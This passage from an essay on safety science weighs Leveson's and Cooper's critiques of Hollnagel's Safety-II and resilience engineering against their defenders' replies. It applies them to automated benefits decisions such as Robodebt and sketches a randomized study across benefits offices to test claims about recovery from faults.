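She also objects that Hollnagel never properly defines what it means for things to "go right". A chemical plant can meet its production target every day while it releases poison. More things going right doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents, and a day without an accident may only have been lucky. Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses that the people involved consider unacceptable. Engineers should identify the conditions that could lead to those losses, then design the system to eliminate or control them.

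Leveson's argument about definitions is strong for automated decisions. Robodebt's managers could have counted every letter sent on time as something going right. Under her approach, they would first have had to name the losses to avoid, such as taking money from someone who owed nothing. They could then have constrained the design, for example by requiring that the software never raise a debt without evidence of what the person earned each fortnight.

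However, she goes too far in dismissing the study of everyday work. She is right that engineers can identify a hazard, such as bad records reaching the benefits software, without watching anyone work. But they may need to watch the office to discover that its only protection against this hazard is one clerk.

Hollnagel's defenders can say that the two approaches belong together. Leveson notes, with some frustration, that his 2014 book ends by recommending conventional methods alongside the new ones. She also quotes his later book, which says that efforts to ensure things go well should replace efforts to prevent them from going wrong. Combining the approaches is easy to defend, but abandoning prevention would be reckless in an office that can stop people's income.

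### Cooper's complaint about evidence

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) asks whether resilience engineering, Safety-II and two related movements, which he groups as the "New View", prevent injuries at work. He finds no peer-reviewed evidence that the New View improves safety. He also says that it has no practical methods of its own and relies on traditional ones. He argues that giving workers more power to decide assumes they will always choose the safe course.

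Cooper relies partly on two literature reviews. By his account, one covered 472 publications on resilience engineering and reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. The other covered 46 works on safety management and concluded that quantitative studies of whether the approach is useful were "entirely missing". He is not a neutral judge, since he works for a safety consultancy and has published on several of the traditional methods he defends. His complaint is also about workplace injuries, not wrong decisions by software.

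Research in healthcare suggests a similar gap. Anderson, Ross and colleagues (2016) wrote that progress in applying the ideas to quality improvement had been slow, and planned to study whether doing so was feasible in hospitals. In *Resilient Health Care*, Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) set out to review how researchers define and study resilience, and which factors develop it. They did not aim to measure how much patients benefit.

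Weak evidence is a wider problem in safety research. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science (2020)* argues that the field is stagnating because theorists argue in speeches and editorials instead of competing through evidence. It calls for researchers to describe how people actually work before prescribing changes. That may be sensible, but more description alone would not answer Cooper.

### What study would settle the matter?

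The best reply to Cooper is that serious failures are too rare to study in an ordinary trial. In their podcast episode *What is the full story about Safety-I and Safety-II?*, Provan and Rae explain Hollnagel's related point that accidents are so isolated and extraordinary that each one is a very uncertain piece of data.

Cooper suggests following more than 30 companies for several years, before and after they adopt the new practices, and matching them with companies that don't. Suppose each organisation has a serious failure once in ten years on average, and the practices would halve that rate. If 30 organisations used the practices for five years and 30 similar ones did not, researchers would expect seven or eight failures in the first group and 15 in the second. They would have only about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result. To raise the chance to 80%, they would need about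 100 organisations in each group.

But this doesn't excuse the lack of evidence, because resilience engineering also makes claims about recovery, which could be tested on small, common disruptions. Suppose each organisation has 20 minor faults during the study, and the practices cut the typical recovery from ten hours to seven. With 20 organisations in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, even if individual recoveries often took a third of the typical time or three times as long, and the organisations' averages differed by about a third.

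A government with 40 benefits offices could run such a study by introducing incident reviews, confidential reporting and rehearsals in 20 offices chosen at random, and in the other 20 a year or two later. Random choice matters because offices that volunteer are probably better managed already. Auditors who did not know which offices had the new practices would measure how long each office took to stop a fault, correct the affected decisions and clear the queue. They would also test whether staff relied on the repaired software too much or too little.

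Counting reported incidents would be misleading, since confidential reporting should increase the number of reports. Recovery times could also mislead if one group had harder faults. The researchers could avoid this by putting the same faults into a copy of each office's software and timing the response. Staff who know about a drill may respond faster than they would to a real fault on a public holiday, so the study should record response times for both drills and real faults.
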